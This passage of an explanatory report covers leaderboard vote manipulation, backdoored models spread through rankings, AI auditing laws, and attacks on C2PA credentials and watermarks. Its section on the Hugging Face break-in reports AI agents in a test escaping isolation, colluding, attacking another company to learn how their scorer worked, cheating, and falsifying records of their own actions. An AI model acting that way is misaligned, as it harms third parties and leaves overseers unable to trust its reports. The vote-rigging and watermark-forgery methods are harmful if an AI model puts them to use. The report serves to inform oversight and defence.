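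- *Strategic prompting* means asking questions that suit the target and then voting honestly. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place on extra prompts in Hungarian.

Nomination works because the Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model a single strength score. Suppose A and B are equally good against most opponents, but A beats C 80% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Each new copy of C gives more weight to A's advantage over B. Nomination and prompting together raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten places.

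The main results assume that the attacker can identify the models, which matters most for strategic voting because the other two methods don't depend on it. In the researchers' tests, identification was more than 80% precise for downloadable models but only around 40 to 50% precise for models kept on developers' own servers. For ethical reasons, the researchers never tried to move the live ranking. Their data set is also far smaller than Arena's main text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes, and they found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the ranking. A gain that took 2,000 false votes in their data might therefore take 100,000 on the text ranking, though Arena's smaller rankings, such as code and search, are about the size they tested.

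This is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of votes that Min and colleagues needed in a much larger data set. The results probably differ partly because the number of votes needed depends on the target model. Fleisig and colleagues found that a model just below a cluster of close competitors is easier to move up, because a gain of a few points puts it ahead of several of them.

Another defence gives more weight to wins by strong models. In tests, it reduced the largest gain from nomination from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. The idea comes from elections. The Bradley-Terry model behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule in which candidates earn points for every rival placed below them. Kiribati uses the Borda count for some elections, and researchers have documented both strategic voting and strategic nomination there. Nauru uses a version that,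 like the defence, changes the weighting, and it seems to have less trouble.

### A high rank as a way to spread malicious models

An attacker may want a high rank for a model with hidden harmful behaviour so that people install it. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could work. The attacker takes a good public model and trains it to misbehave in certain cases, for example by writing negatively whenever a prompt mentions a particular company. The training also preserves the model's general ability, so it still scores well. If the ranking uses public test questions, the attacker can train the model on those too. If it uses votes, the attacker can train the model to write in a recognisable style, then vote for its answers.

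The researchers built such models for four tasks, including writing text and generating speech, and reached competitive scores. Of the 24 leaderboards they surveyed, 13 accepted models from outsiders. People also readily download models from individuals they don't know. In May 2025, a compressed copy of a Microsoft model, uploaded by a private person, had 304,000 downloads, almost as many as the original's 316,000. An unknown uploader can therefore reach many users, but these figures don't establish that a high rank caused the downloads. The study demonstrated the method but reported no case of criminals using it. Malicious models can also reach users through download sites without any ranking (see the section on model provenance).

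### What has happened on the live ranking

The documented distortions of Arena's ranking came from developers who used or stretched its rules. No vote-rigging campaign is publicly known. Arena said in the paper by Huang and colleagues that it was not aware of any attempt, and Castle, which sells bot protection and so has an interest in finding such attacks, did not report one in 2026 either. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. It described these votes as arbitrary, and they could have come from careless visitors as easily as from attackers.

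An attack spread over many accounts might leave no obvious trace, and it would only need to last until a bet pays out. In June 2026 a song briefly topped Spotify's US chart, and the betting site Kalshi paid out on that result. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. According to Castle, which describes the case, nobody has publicly shown a link between the streams and the bets.

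Most people who relied on Arena's ranking had stopped checking it against their own experience, but those who still tried the models noticed something was wrong before outsiders had data on it. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI engineer, grew suspicious when a Gemini model ranked far above the rest but did worse when he used it himself.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Arena measures which answers visitors prefer, and readers treat the result as a measure of how good a model is. That works only as long as developers don't pursue visitors' votes at the expense of the model's quality.

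One way to tell optimising for a measure from attacking it is to ask whether a new group of honest voters, using ordinary prompts, would give the model a similar score.

| Practice | Would fresh votes confirm the score? | Known on the live ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning a model to please voters | Yes | Yes |
| Testing one model and releasing another | Only for the tested model | Yes, Meta in 2025 |
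| Testing many variants and publishing the best | Partly, since some of the lead was luck | Yes |
| Steering the prompts | No | No |
| Casting false votes | No | No |

If a model is tuned to please voters, its score accurately measures their preference, and the mistake is to read the score as more than that. False votes make the score wrong even as a measure of preference. The practices in between are harder to classify. Voters on a steered prompt may all be honest, yet the score is as misleading as a rigged one. A developer that tests 27 variants may only want to find the best one, but it still benefits from luck.

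New votes can correct a lucky or rigged score, but they don't help when voters prefer something other than quality. To address that, Arena has to change what it measures, and the new measures can also have flaws. In 2026 it began scoring AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, by how they behave during real work. One score counted how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Models that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, and a model that got things right the first time earned none. Arena changed the formula in September.

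In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which ranks models by failures such as taking actions nobody authorised or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Developers now have a reason to reduce these failures, but also to make them harder for Arena to detect, since either would improve a model's rank.

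## Independent evaluators and certifiers of AI safety

Specialist organisations try to answer questions such as whether a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at any given time, could help somebody plan a cyberattack, and whether its developer guards it against theft. Visitors to Arena can't tell this from choosing the answer they like better. The organisations may see a model before its release, and sometimes get access that the public never has. Their verification signal is usually a written report with many qualifications. New laws will add simpler signals, such as a state registration number for the evaluator.

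### Who evaluates frontier models now

METR, a non-profit organisation in California, studies whether AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own and whether they might escape human control. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). The pilot assessed each company as a whole, because a model can do harm inside the company before its release.

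The UK and US governments have their own evaluators, the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both are taxpayer-funded and have mostly tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. The governments set them up to test and advise, without the power to block a release. Private firms such as Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, do similar work, often for a fee from the developer.

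Most outside assessments use only public information and products that anyone can try (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). When a developer allows more access, a private contract sets the terms, and the developer can influence what the evaluators examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

Developers use evaluators' findings to decide which safeguards a model needs and quote them in the safety reports published with a release. Governments use them to judge new threats. So far a bad result has rarely had direct legal consequences, but that may change. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that qualified third parties should test every model above a certain size and that those that fail should not be released. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes him comparing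 models to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval. Under such a rule, all of a developer's sales of a model would depend on a passing result.

### A proposal for auditing whole companies

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify AI companies' safety and security claims and to assess the companies' practices against laws and industry standards. The auditors would interview staff and see confidential material such as the inner workings of models, training records and minutes of safety decisions. They argue that testing the model alone is not enough, because a model could pass every test while the company fails to protect it from theft or runs a more dangerous version internally.

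Audits can differ greatly in thoroughness, so the proposal grades them by AI Assurance Level (AAL).

| Level | How much the auditor takes on trust | Can auditors do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mainly covers a particular system | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
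| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet |

At the levels possible today, an honest and competent auditor could still miss a serious deception. Readers could see this limit from the grade, whereas a SOC 2 badge doesn't show a buyer how thoroughly the accountant checked. But grades could also mislead people in a new way, because they describe the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the company. A thorough AAL-2 audit might conclude that a company is reckless. A company that advertises "AAL-2" without the audit's conclusion would be encouraging customers to assume that the audit found it safe.

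An accurate finding can become misleading within days because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. The auditor would not have to withdraw the finding, but customers would still have to find out that it had lapsed.

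To keep auditors independent, the proposal would require them to disclose their financial ties and would standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. Anyone moving between an auditor and an AI company, in either direction, would have to wait before starting the new job. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Gujarat has tested one approach, which combines random assignment, a central fund and re-checks, though AI auditing has far fewer qualified firms to assign.

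Finally, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" would inspect auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has inspected the auditors of US listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Such a body could catch an auditor who signs reports without doing the work. It would also become an issuer that everyone relies on, so the same questions about payment and security would apply to it.

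Many of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would gain work or influence from more auditing. They also know better than most people what evaluators currently don't get to see.

### What California's laws require

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 lets California designate auditors with proven expertise, and AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state. Neither law requires an AI company to undergo an audit.

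The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization". Applicants must submit their qualifications and their proposed tests and methods. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and are free of control by the companies they assess. They may charge those companies reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

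That condition rules out a fee that depends on a pass, but it doesn't remove the pressure that affected credit ratings. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an evaluator earns $1 million from each yearly audit and expects to keep a satisfied client for five years. A critical report in the first year doesn't reduce that year's fee, but it may cost the evaluator $4 million in later fees.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds it must consider include false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, failure to follow proper standards and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because one organisation may hold several developers' secrets. SB 813 doesn't say how customers would learn that an organisation had lost its designation.

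SB 813 originally offered developers a large legal benefit for certification. The March 2025 version would have given them civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes another version, which would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. Under the final law, an audit carried out under a standard identified through the new process is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over such harm.

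This change would make a false certificate less attractive. With immunity, a developer expecting to pay $50 million in damages could have avoided paying any of it by getting even the weakest audit, much as a credit rating could be worth buying because regulations required one. Under the final law, the injured person's lawyers can argue in court that the audit was poor.

### A register of auditors, but not of audits

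*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the agency to open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must register first. Auditors must tell the agency which standards they follow and what supports any claims about the accuracy of their methods, but they don't have to pass an examination.

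Registered auditors may not have financial or other ties to a company that could be expected to impair their independence, although a reasonable fee doesn't count. They may not audit their own work. Someone who held a relevant job at a company can't help audit it for 12 months afterwards. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit, but they can do so as soon as it ends. This is weaker than the rule Brundage and colleagues propose. An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months.

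Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors are barred from punishing employees who do. An auditor who breaks the rules can be removed from the register and referred to the attorney general, but first gets a chance to correct or contest the alleged violation. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and reporting by following their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates them. Many of those standards already apply to SOC 2 examiners, so the effectiveness of this option depends on how well the profession enforces them.

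The auditor must give the audited company a report on the results, the limits of the audit and any gaps in the auditor's access, but AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. Customers will therefore be able to check that an auditor is registered, but not whether it examined a given product or what it found. By contrast, certificate logs list the certificates themselves, which is how Google could find certificates issued in its name that it had never requested.

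Every advertisement for these audits must display the auditor's registration number. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement by California, but customers who see a state-issued number in an advertisement may never visit the website.

### Illinois, other states and Congress

Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)). It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must hire the auditors and give them all the material they reasonably need. The auditors report whether the developer has followed the law and disclose their own conflicts of interest, and the developer publishes a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

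Illinois has thus created demand for frontier audits, while California has set rules for auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but few settled standards exist for auditing frontier AI. If developers can choose among auditors with very different methods, they can shop for a lenient one, as the sellers of mortgage bonds could.

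Elsewhere the idea is at an earlier stage. Connecticut has pursued a pilot programme, Virginia has pursued a study, and Ohio has a bill to set up verification organisations.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have required large developers to hire a verification organisation twice a year to check their compliance and whether their safety measures were adequate. CAISI would have licensed these organisations, received their results and disciplined any that broke the rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden state laws for three years.

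Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It keeps the independent audits, adds rules on reporting incidents, and varies its requirements with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, including one that would require outside audits, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

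### Should a state designate auditors this early?

Supporters of the California laws argue that audits can't be worth much until somebody defines a qualified auditor, so California had to set up the auditing profession first. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the Assembly committee that there are no reliable standards for who may test advanced AI. Earlier bills to require audits in California had failed or lost that requirement. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who could conduct audits and to what standard, and it cited business groups that had complained about this. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, also argues that California had to act because the federal government would not.

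The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said the two bills "put the cart before the horse". In a letter of 25 August 2026, BSA (2026) argued that California should first decide which uses of AI need an outside audit and what the audit should examine. Official approval now could favour methods that turn out to be poor.

Its strongest objection is that customers and courts may take the state's designation as proof of competence, even though SB 813 does not require applicants to have any minimum experience, accreditation from a recognised body or independently validated methods. The agency could still set strict criteria before 2028, so this is a risk in the law rather than a flaw in any designation so far.

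BSA also warned that voluntary audits may become mandatory in practice. If courts consider whether a company had an audit, careful lawyers will advise every client to get one. The final law says that failing to follow a standard does not by itself make a company liable, but BSA had wanted the same protection for companies that choose not to have an audit. Companies that buy audits mainly for protection in court have little reason to pay for thorough ones, as the market for SOC 2 reports suggests.

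BSA instead recommends that companies assess the impact of high-risk systems and manage the risks themselves. This would avoid a misleading badge, but outsiders would have to trust the companies' own accounts, which is the problem independent audits are meant to solve.

### False claims of approval

A developer could claim that a respected evaluator had approved its model when the evaluator had only tested it, or had never seen it. No invented approval from a frontier AI evaluator seems to be publicly known, so for now this attack is only expected. Such a claim would be hard to get away with today because only a few evaluators matter, they publish many of their findings, and journalists can call them. If audits become common and stay confidential, customers will find such claims much harder to check. A public list of completed audits, with their dates and scope, would remove most of the opportunity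 for false claims without revealing any secrets.

Exaggeration is more likely than outright invention. "Tested by METR" could be perfectly true of a model about which METR had serious concerns.

### Financial dependence, and dependence on access

Evaluators already have an incentive to please developers that choose and pay them, though there is no public proof that this has changed a finding about a frontier model. METR avoids the most direct form of this incentive by refusing payment from developers for its independent assessments, and governments avoid it by funding their own institutes.

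But an evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to investigate. In August 2026, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated an incident at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their terms. The investigators took no payment and worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, except the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

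The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They also praised the company for sharing more than a thousand unedited transcripts. Still, an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to prevent a recurrence, or some related incidents, including a later compromise of OpenAI's systems.

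Anthropic's policy proposals of June 2026 address both kinds of dependence. Evaluators would have the right to see the developer's unedited risk report and its most capable models. They would publish their disagreements with the report and say whether the developer was justified in withholding parts of it. Governments could fund the evaluators directly or arrange a common fund.

### Stealing tests and access

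Evaluators hold things worth stealing. A developer that obtained a test's secret questions could train its model on them and get a high score without making the model safer. A criminal might want the evaluator's access to a model, since evaluators sometimes test versions with fewer safeguards than the public version. An evaluator may also hold confidential material from several competing developers, so a single break-in could expose them all. The breach at Mercor, a contractor that serves several AI companies, showed how this can happen.

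No outsider is publicly known to have stolen a frontier evaluator's tests or model access in this way. But in July 2026, AI agents being tested broke into another company's systems to learn how the test worked.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well they can attack software. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. These figures come from the investigation by Wijk and colleagues.

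Many of the agents on the board had tasks that OpenAI had made impossible by mistake, so they could pass only by cheating. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. The investigators concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was meant mainly to find out how this scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The scorer did not actually check their records as they expected.

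Once the attack began, more than 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined in. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside the limits of the test. They also wrote that they were generally inclined to help the other agents, and some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information.

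Three investigators had six days to examine a huge amount of material, and they inferred the motive largely from what the agents wrote. The agents' written reasoning may be incomplete, though many openly described cheating in it. The impossible tasks also make it hard to say how often agents would behave this way in a better-designed test. Still, the investigation corrected the early public account, reported by The Decoder in July, that the agents broke in to steal solutions. Outsiders could not have tested that explanation without the transcripts.

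The agents wanted a passing score, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that they cared how many people would later trust the result. The attack therefore does not fit the idea that people's reliance on a signal draws attackers to it. They could have attacked a test with one reader for the same reason. However, a false score does more harm when regulators, customers and courts all act on it.

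### When the evidence comes from the system under test

Staged evidence is a known problem in other audits. Meta ranked high on Arena with a different model from the one it released, and Delve's accuser alleged that customers accepted ready-made records of meetings that never took place. There appears to be no public case of a developer deceiving a frontier safety evaluator in this way. An auditor can check for this by comparing the tested model with the released one and interviewing staff separately.

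At OpenAI, however, the tested agents falsified some of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained falsified actions, all on a small scale. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people, but the same records could also have misled a human auditor who relied on them.

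Volkswagen's diesel cars are a partial precedent. Their software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, a deception that came to light in 2015. Engineers had written the software to do this, so investigators had people to question and documents to find. By contrast, nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face or falsify their records. An honest developer could therefore give false evidence to an honest auditor without either of them knowing. This could happen even in an AAL-4 audit, which would rule out deception by the company but not, by itself, by its model.

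Researchers have also seen signs that models can recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use.

Evaluators can respond by treating the system under test as a possible intruder. They can store records where it cannot change them, keep the scoring method and answers off any network it can reach, and check that supposedly isolated agents are isolated. These precautions cost money and make tests less realistic, since agents in ordinary use often have internet access and work together. The precautions also have to improve as models do, because an evaluator that could safely contain models when it was accredited last year may not be able to contain newer ones.

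Investigating failures in real use provides evidence that does not depend on a staged test. METR documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies in its report on early 2026, and later called on them to record such incidents systematically. According to The Decoder, it wants the most serious ones investigated more deeply, ideally by independent researchers or at least with their review. Air accident investigators do similar work, but they have legal powers to obtain evidence and don't need the airline's permission to publish.

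## Content Credentials and watermarks: proof of where media came from

Photos and videos can now carry records of how they were made. People want these records because they often can't tell a photo from an AI-generated picture by looking. But the records are only as reliable as the camera or program that writes them. For example, the AI agents that OpenAI tested in July 2026 falsified some of the records of their own work.

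The best-known proof of where media came from is the Content Credential, a signed record attached to the file. Its rules come from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose more than 300 members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. AI companies also use watermarks, which are patterns hidden in the picture itself, to mark what their models produce.

### How a Content Credential works

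C2PA (2025) calls the signed record a manifest. For a photo, the process works like this:

1. The camera writes statements about the picture into the manifest, for example that it created the picture.
2. It adds a hash of the file, the same kind of short fingerprint that certificate logs use.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key. A certificate from an authority on C2PA's list of trusted issuers vouches for the key.
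4. If the camera is online, it can also get a signed date from a timestamp authority.
5. Later, a program called a validator recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on the list.

If somebody changes the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, and if they change the manifest, the signature check fails. An editing program that supports the standard adds its own manifest, which refers to the earlier one, so the file carries its history.

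A valid credential shows that a listed product signed the record and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since, but not that the record is true. For instance, a camera pointed at a fake picture on a screen will correctly sign the resulting photo. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a check meant to confirm that the subject was three-dimensional. C2PA also warns in its security guidance that an attacker could feed false data into a camera between the lens and the processor.

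### What a watermark shows

Software adds an invisible watermark by slightly changing an image's pixels in a pattern that a detector can later find. Meta's Pixel Seal, for example, hides 256 bits in each image. The detector reads 256 bits from any image and counts how many match the expected ones. In an unmarked image, about half should match by chance.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) tested Pixel Seal on 500 images and counted an image as watermarked if more than 75% of the bits read from it matched the watermark. On average, 50.2% of the bits matched before marking and 99.9% afterwards. If each bit from an unmarked image matches as randomly as a coin toss, the chance of passing 75% is below one in a quadrillion, so if a detector like this finds a watermark in a real photo, somebody probably put it there.

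| | Content Credential | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the file, alongside the picture | In the pixels |
| What a positive result shows | A listed product signed this record | The pattern is present |
| What it leaves open | Whether the record is true | Who added the pattern |
| Does it survive a screenshot? | No | Often |

A missing credential or watermark proves little about where media came from. Social media sites often strip credentials when they resize pictures, and many AI tools never add a watermark. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking.

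### The Nikon camera that signed other people's pictures

On 27 August 2025 Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera, offering a trial version through a service aimed mainly at media organisations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust. Eight days later the company confirmed a serious flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had found.

The Nikon Z6 III's multiple-exposure function combines two shots into one picture, and it accepted a shot from another camera as the first. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes Horshack's test. He used a camera without credentials to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!", then moved the memory card to a camera with credentials and took the second exposure with the lens cap on. The combined picture showed only the graphic, but the second camera signed it,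 and a public validator accepted it. He later got the camera to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

This was false issuance, because Horshack deceived the camera without stealing a key or breaking any encryption.

Nikon suspended the service, which stopped new cameras from getting certificates. Cameras that already had a certificate could still sign pictures if their owners did not connect them to Nikon's cloud service. Later in September, Nikon told users that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). As a result, the credentials on honest photographers' existing pictures no longer counted as proof either.

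The forged pictures still passed, because public validators did not check for revocation unless the user changed a setting. When Horshack forced the check, his forgeries failed. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn the check on by default, and said Nikon had done everything it could. heise online's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites still accepted the forgeries.

The problem persisted the following spring, when Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues tested one of the AI images in two validators for *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). Adobe's validator reported a valid signature and Verifieddit reported an invalid one, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The researchers date the revocation to November 2025, although Horshack's forced check had already failed in September.

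Nikon's service was still disabled in late August 2026, a year after its launch, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). Nikon released another update for the Z6III in October, but the changes listed first in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) concern remote controls and lenses, so the service's status after August is unclear.

### Why a validator may ignore revocation

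C2PA deliberately made the revocation check optional. One reason is privacy, since a validator that asks the certificate authority about each picture reveals something about what its user is viewing. Another is that a press photo should remain verifiable long after the camera's certificate has expired. *Trust lists*, a developer guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, explains that a timestamp can show that a signature was made while the certificate was valid. Validators therefore do not need to ask about revocation when somebody opens the picture.

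This works well if a thief steals a key on a known date, because pictures signed before the theft remain trustworthy. It fails in a case like Nikon's, where the camera signed the forgeries while its certificate was still valid, so an accurate timestamp would make them look more trustworthy. C2PA allows an issuer to revoke signatures from a particular period, but this has no effect on validators that don't check for revocation.

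Golaszewski and colleagues argue that privacy is no reason to skip checking whether a certificate has been revoked. A validator could download a complete list of revoked certificates and search it without revealing which picture the user had opened. Browser makers already distribute such lists for websites, but C2PA's rules forbid these lists and allow only queries about individual certificates.

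### Replaceable dates and other flaws

The same researchers carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols, using mathematical methods to look for ways an attacker could make the signing device and the validator disagree. They found that an attacker can replace the timestamp, and the validator will display the new date without a warning. This is possible because the timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp.

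An honest timestamp authority certifies the current time, so this trick could presumably make a picture look newer but not older. Someone could then pass off a photo of an old disaster as today's news.

The researchers also changed a photo's location without breaking its signature, and a validator displayed the false location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves the location out of the data it hashes, which C2PA allows so that people can remove private details later.

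Credentials can also stop working on authentic images. An image from a trial by Arizona's secretary of state passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

C2PA runs a programme that certifies cameras, editing software and validators, but Golaszewski and colleagues say the programme relies largely on what companies report about their own products. In their tests, certified validators sometimes gave contradictory results, which supports this criticism. The researchers concluded that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. The following month, Canon (2026) began offering news organisations a C2PA system in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

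C2PA does not seem to have published a reply to the analysis. In a September 2025 paper answering earlier criticism, it defended the use of certificates as a well-tested method and stressed that a credential does not show whether the recorded history is true. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, Google's Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns.

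Neal Krawetz, one of the researchers, has long criticized C2PA and has developed a rival way of signing media. That is a reason for some caution about the team's general verdict, but the validators' contradictory results don't depend on anyone's opinion of C2PA.

### When the credential and the watermark disagree

Using both a credential and a watermark should be safer than using either alone, because they fail in different ways, but only if somebody compares them. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 pictures with an AI model, added watermarks and then signed each picture twice. One manifest truthfully said that AI had made the picture. The other described it as edited in a photo program and left out the field that discloses AI use, an omission C2PA's rules permit.

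Both versions of every picture had an intact signature, and the detector found the watermark in all of them. The researchers checked both versions of one picture on C2PA's public Verify site. The site described the version with the truthful manifest as AI-generated and the version with the misleading manifest as edited by a person, with no mention of AI. The site reads only the manifest, so the watermark did not affect the result.

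The site did warn that it did not recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves. A forger would need a trusted certificate to avoid the warning. The researchers argue that a forger could get the same result by making a small change to an AI picture in an ordinary editing program that supports C2PA and exporting it, but they did not test this with a trusted certificate.

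They also built a check that reads both signals and flags an image if the watermark indicates AI and the manifest does not. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including those that had been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The score was perfect partly because the researchers used one strong watermark and knew exactly which bits to look for.

But if forgers can copy watermarks, they could turn this check against honest photographers. They could add a forged AI watermark to a real photo and sign the photo again in an editing program. The check would then label the real photo as a fake that carries valid credentials.

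### Making a real picture look fake

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) describes "reversal attacks", which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. The study is by Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA.

In one example, an attacker opens a real photo in an AI editing tool and makes a trivial change, such as erasing a small object. The tool records that AI modified part of the picture and adds a watermark. A crude checking site then labels the whole photo as AI-generated or modified, and the attacker can dismiss it as fake. The harm comes from reading too much into signals that are all accurate.

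Young and colleagues suggest that checking sites should show where the edit was and, if possible, a small copy of the original. A viewer could then see that the change did not matter. This works only if social media sites preserve those details and viewers look at them.

A reversal attack becomes more useful as people trust the label more. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a million people see a real video of police beating a protester, and somebody gets an AI label attached to it. If the share of viewers who dismiss any video with that label rises from 5% to 80%, the number who reject this one rises from 50,000 to 800,000, though attaching the label takes no more effort.

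Widespread use of credentials would also cast doubt on photos that have none. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 real photos and 100 fakes, and no fake has a valid credential.

| Share of real photos with a credential | Real photos without one | Fakes without one | Chance that a photo without one is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 95% | 50 | 100 | 67% |

When few photos have credentials, stripping them from a real photo achieves little. Once almost every real photo has them, stripping them makes people think the photo is probably fake. A newsroom would then be right to be more suspicious of unsigned photos, but it would also be more likely to doubt a real photo of an atrocity taken by a witness whose phone doesn't add credentials. Young and colleagues raise this concern about people who record human rights abuses.

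### Removing a watermark and forging one

An attacker has to remove the watermark from an AI picture to pass it off as a photo, or add a forged one to a real photo to discredit it.

Watermark removal is the better-documented problem. Young and colleagues report that recent methods, including the winning entry in a 2024 research contest, removed invisible watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality. Visible watermarks are even easier to remove, and tools for removing them from videos made with OpenAI's Sora 2 spread across the web in October 2025.

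Attackers can forge an ordinary watermark because it has no digital signature. In 2025 Andreas Müller and colleagues showed that an attacker could use a single watermarked picture and an unrelated AI model to copy some watermarks onto real photos. The attack worked on watermarks built into the random noise that an image generator starts from. Google's SynthID adds its watermark to finished images instead, so the result does not apply to it.

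Access to a detector creates a more general risk, because an attacker can submit slightly altered copies of a picture and learn from the results. Researchers have used such access both to remove watermarks and to add them to other files. Google lets the public check images for SynthID in its Gemini app. How much this helps an attacker would depend on how many images they can submit and how detailed the results are. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before opening a detector to the public.

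Linking the watermark to a stored credential would make forgery harder. The watermark would contain a number that leads to the original picture's credential. If somebody copied the watermark onto another picture, the number would lead to a credential with a hash that doesn't match the new picture. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from credentials, watermarks and a third method, which searches a database for similar pictures. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in each of these the file either had a valid credential or had a watermark that led to a stored credential with a matching hash.

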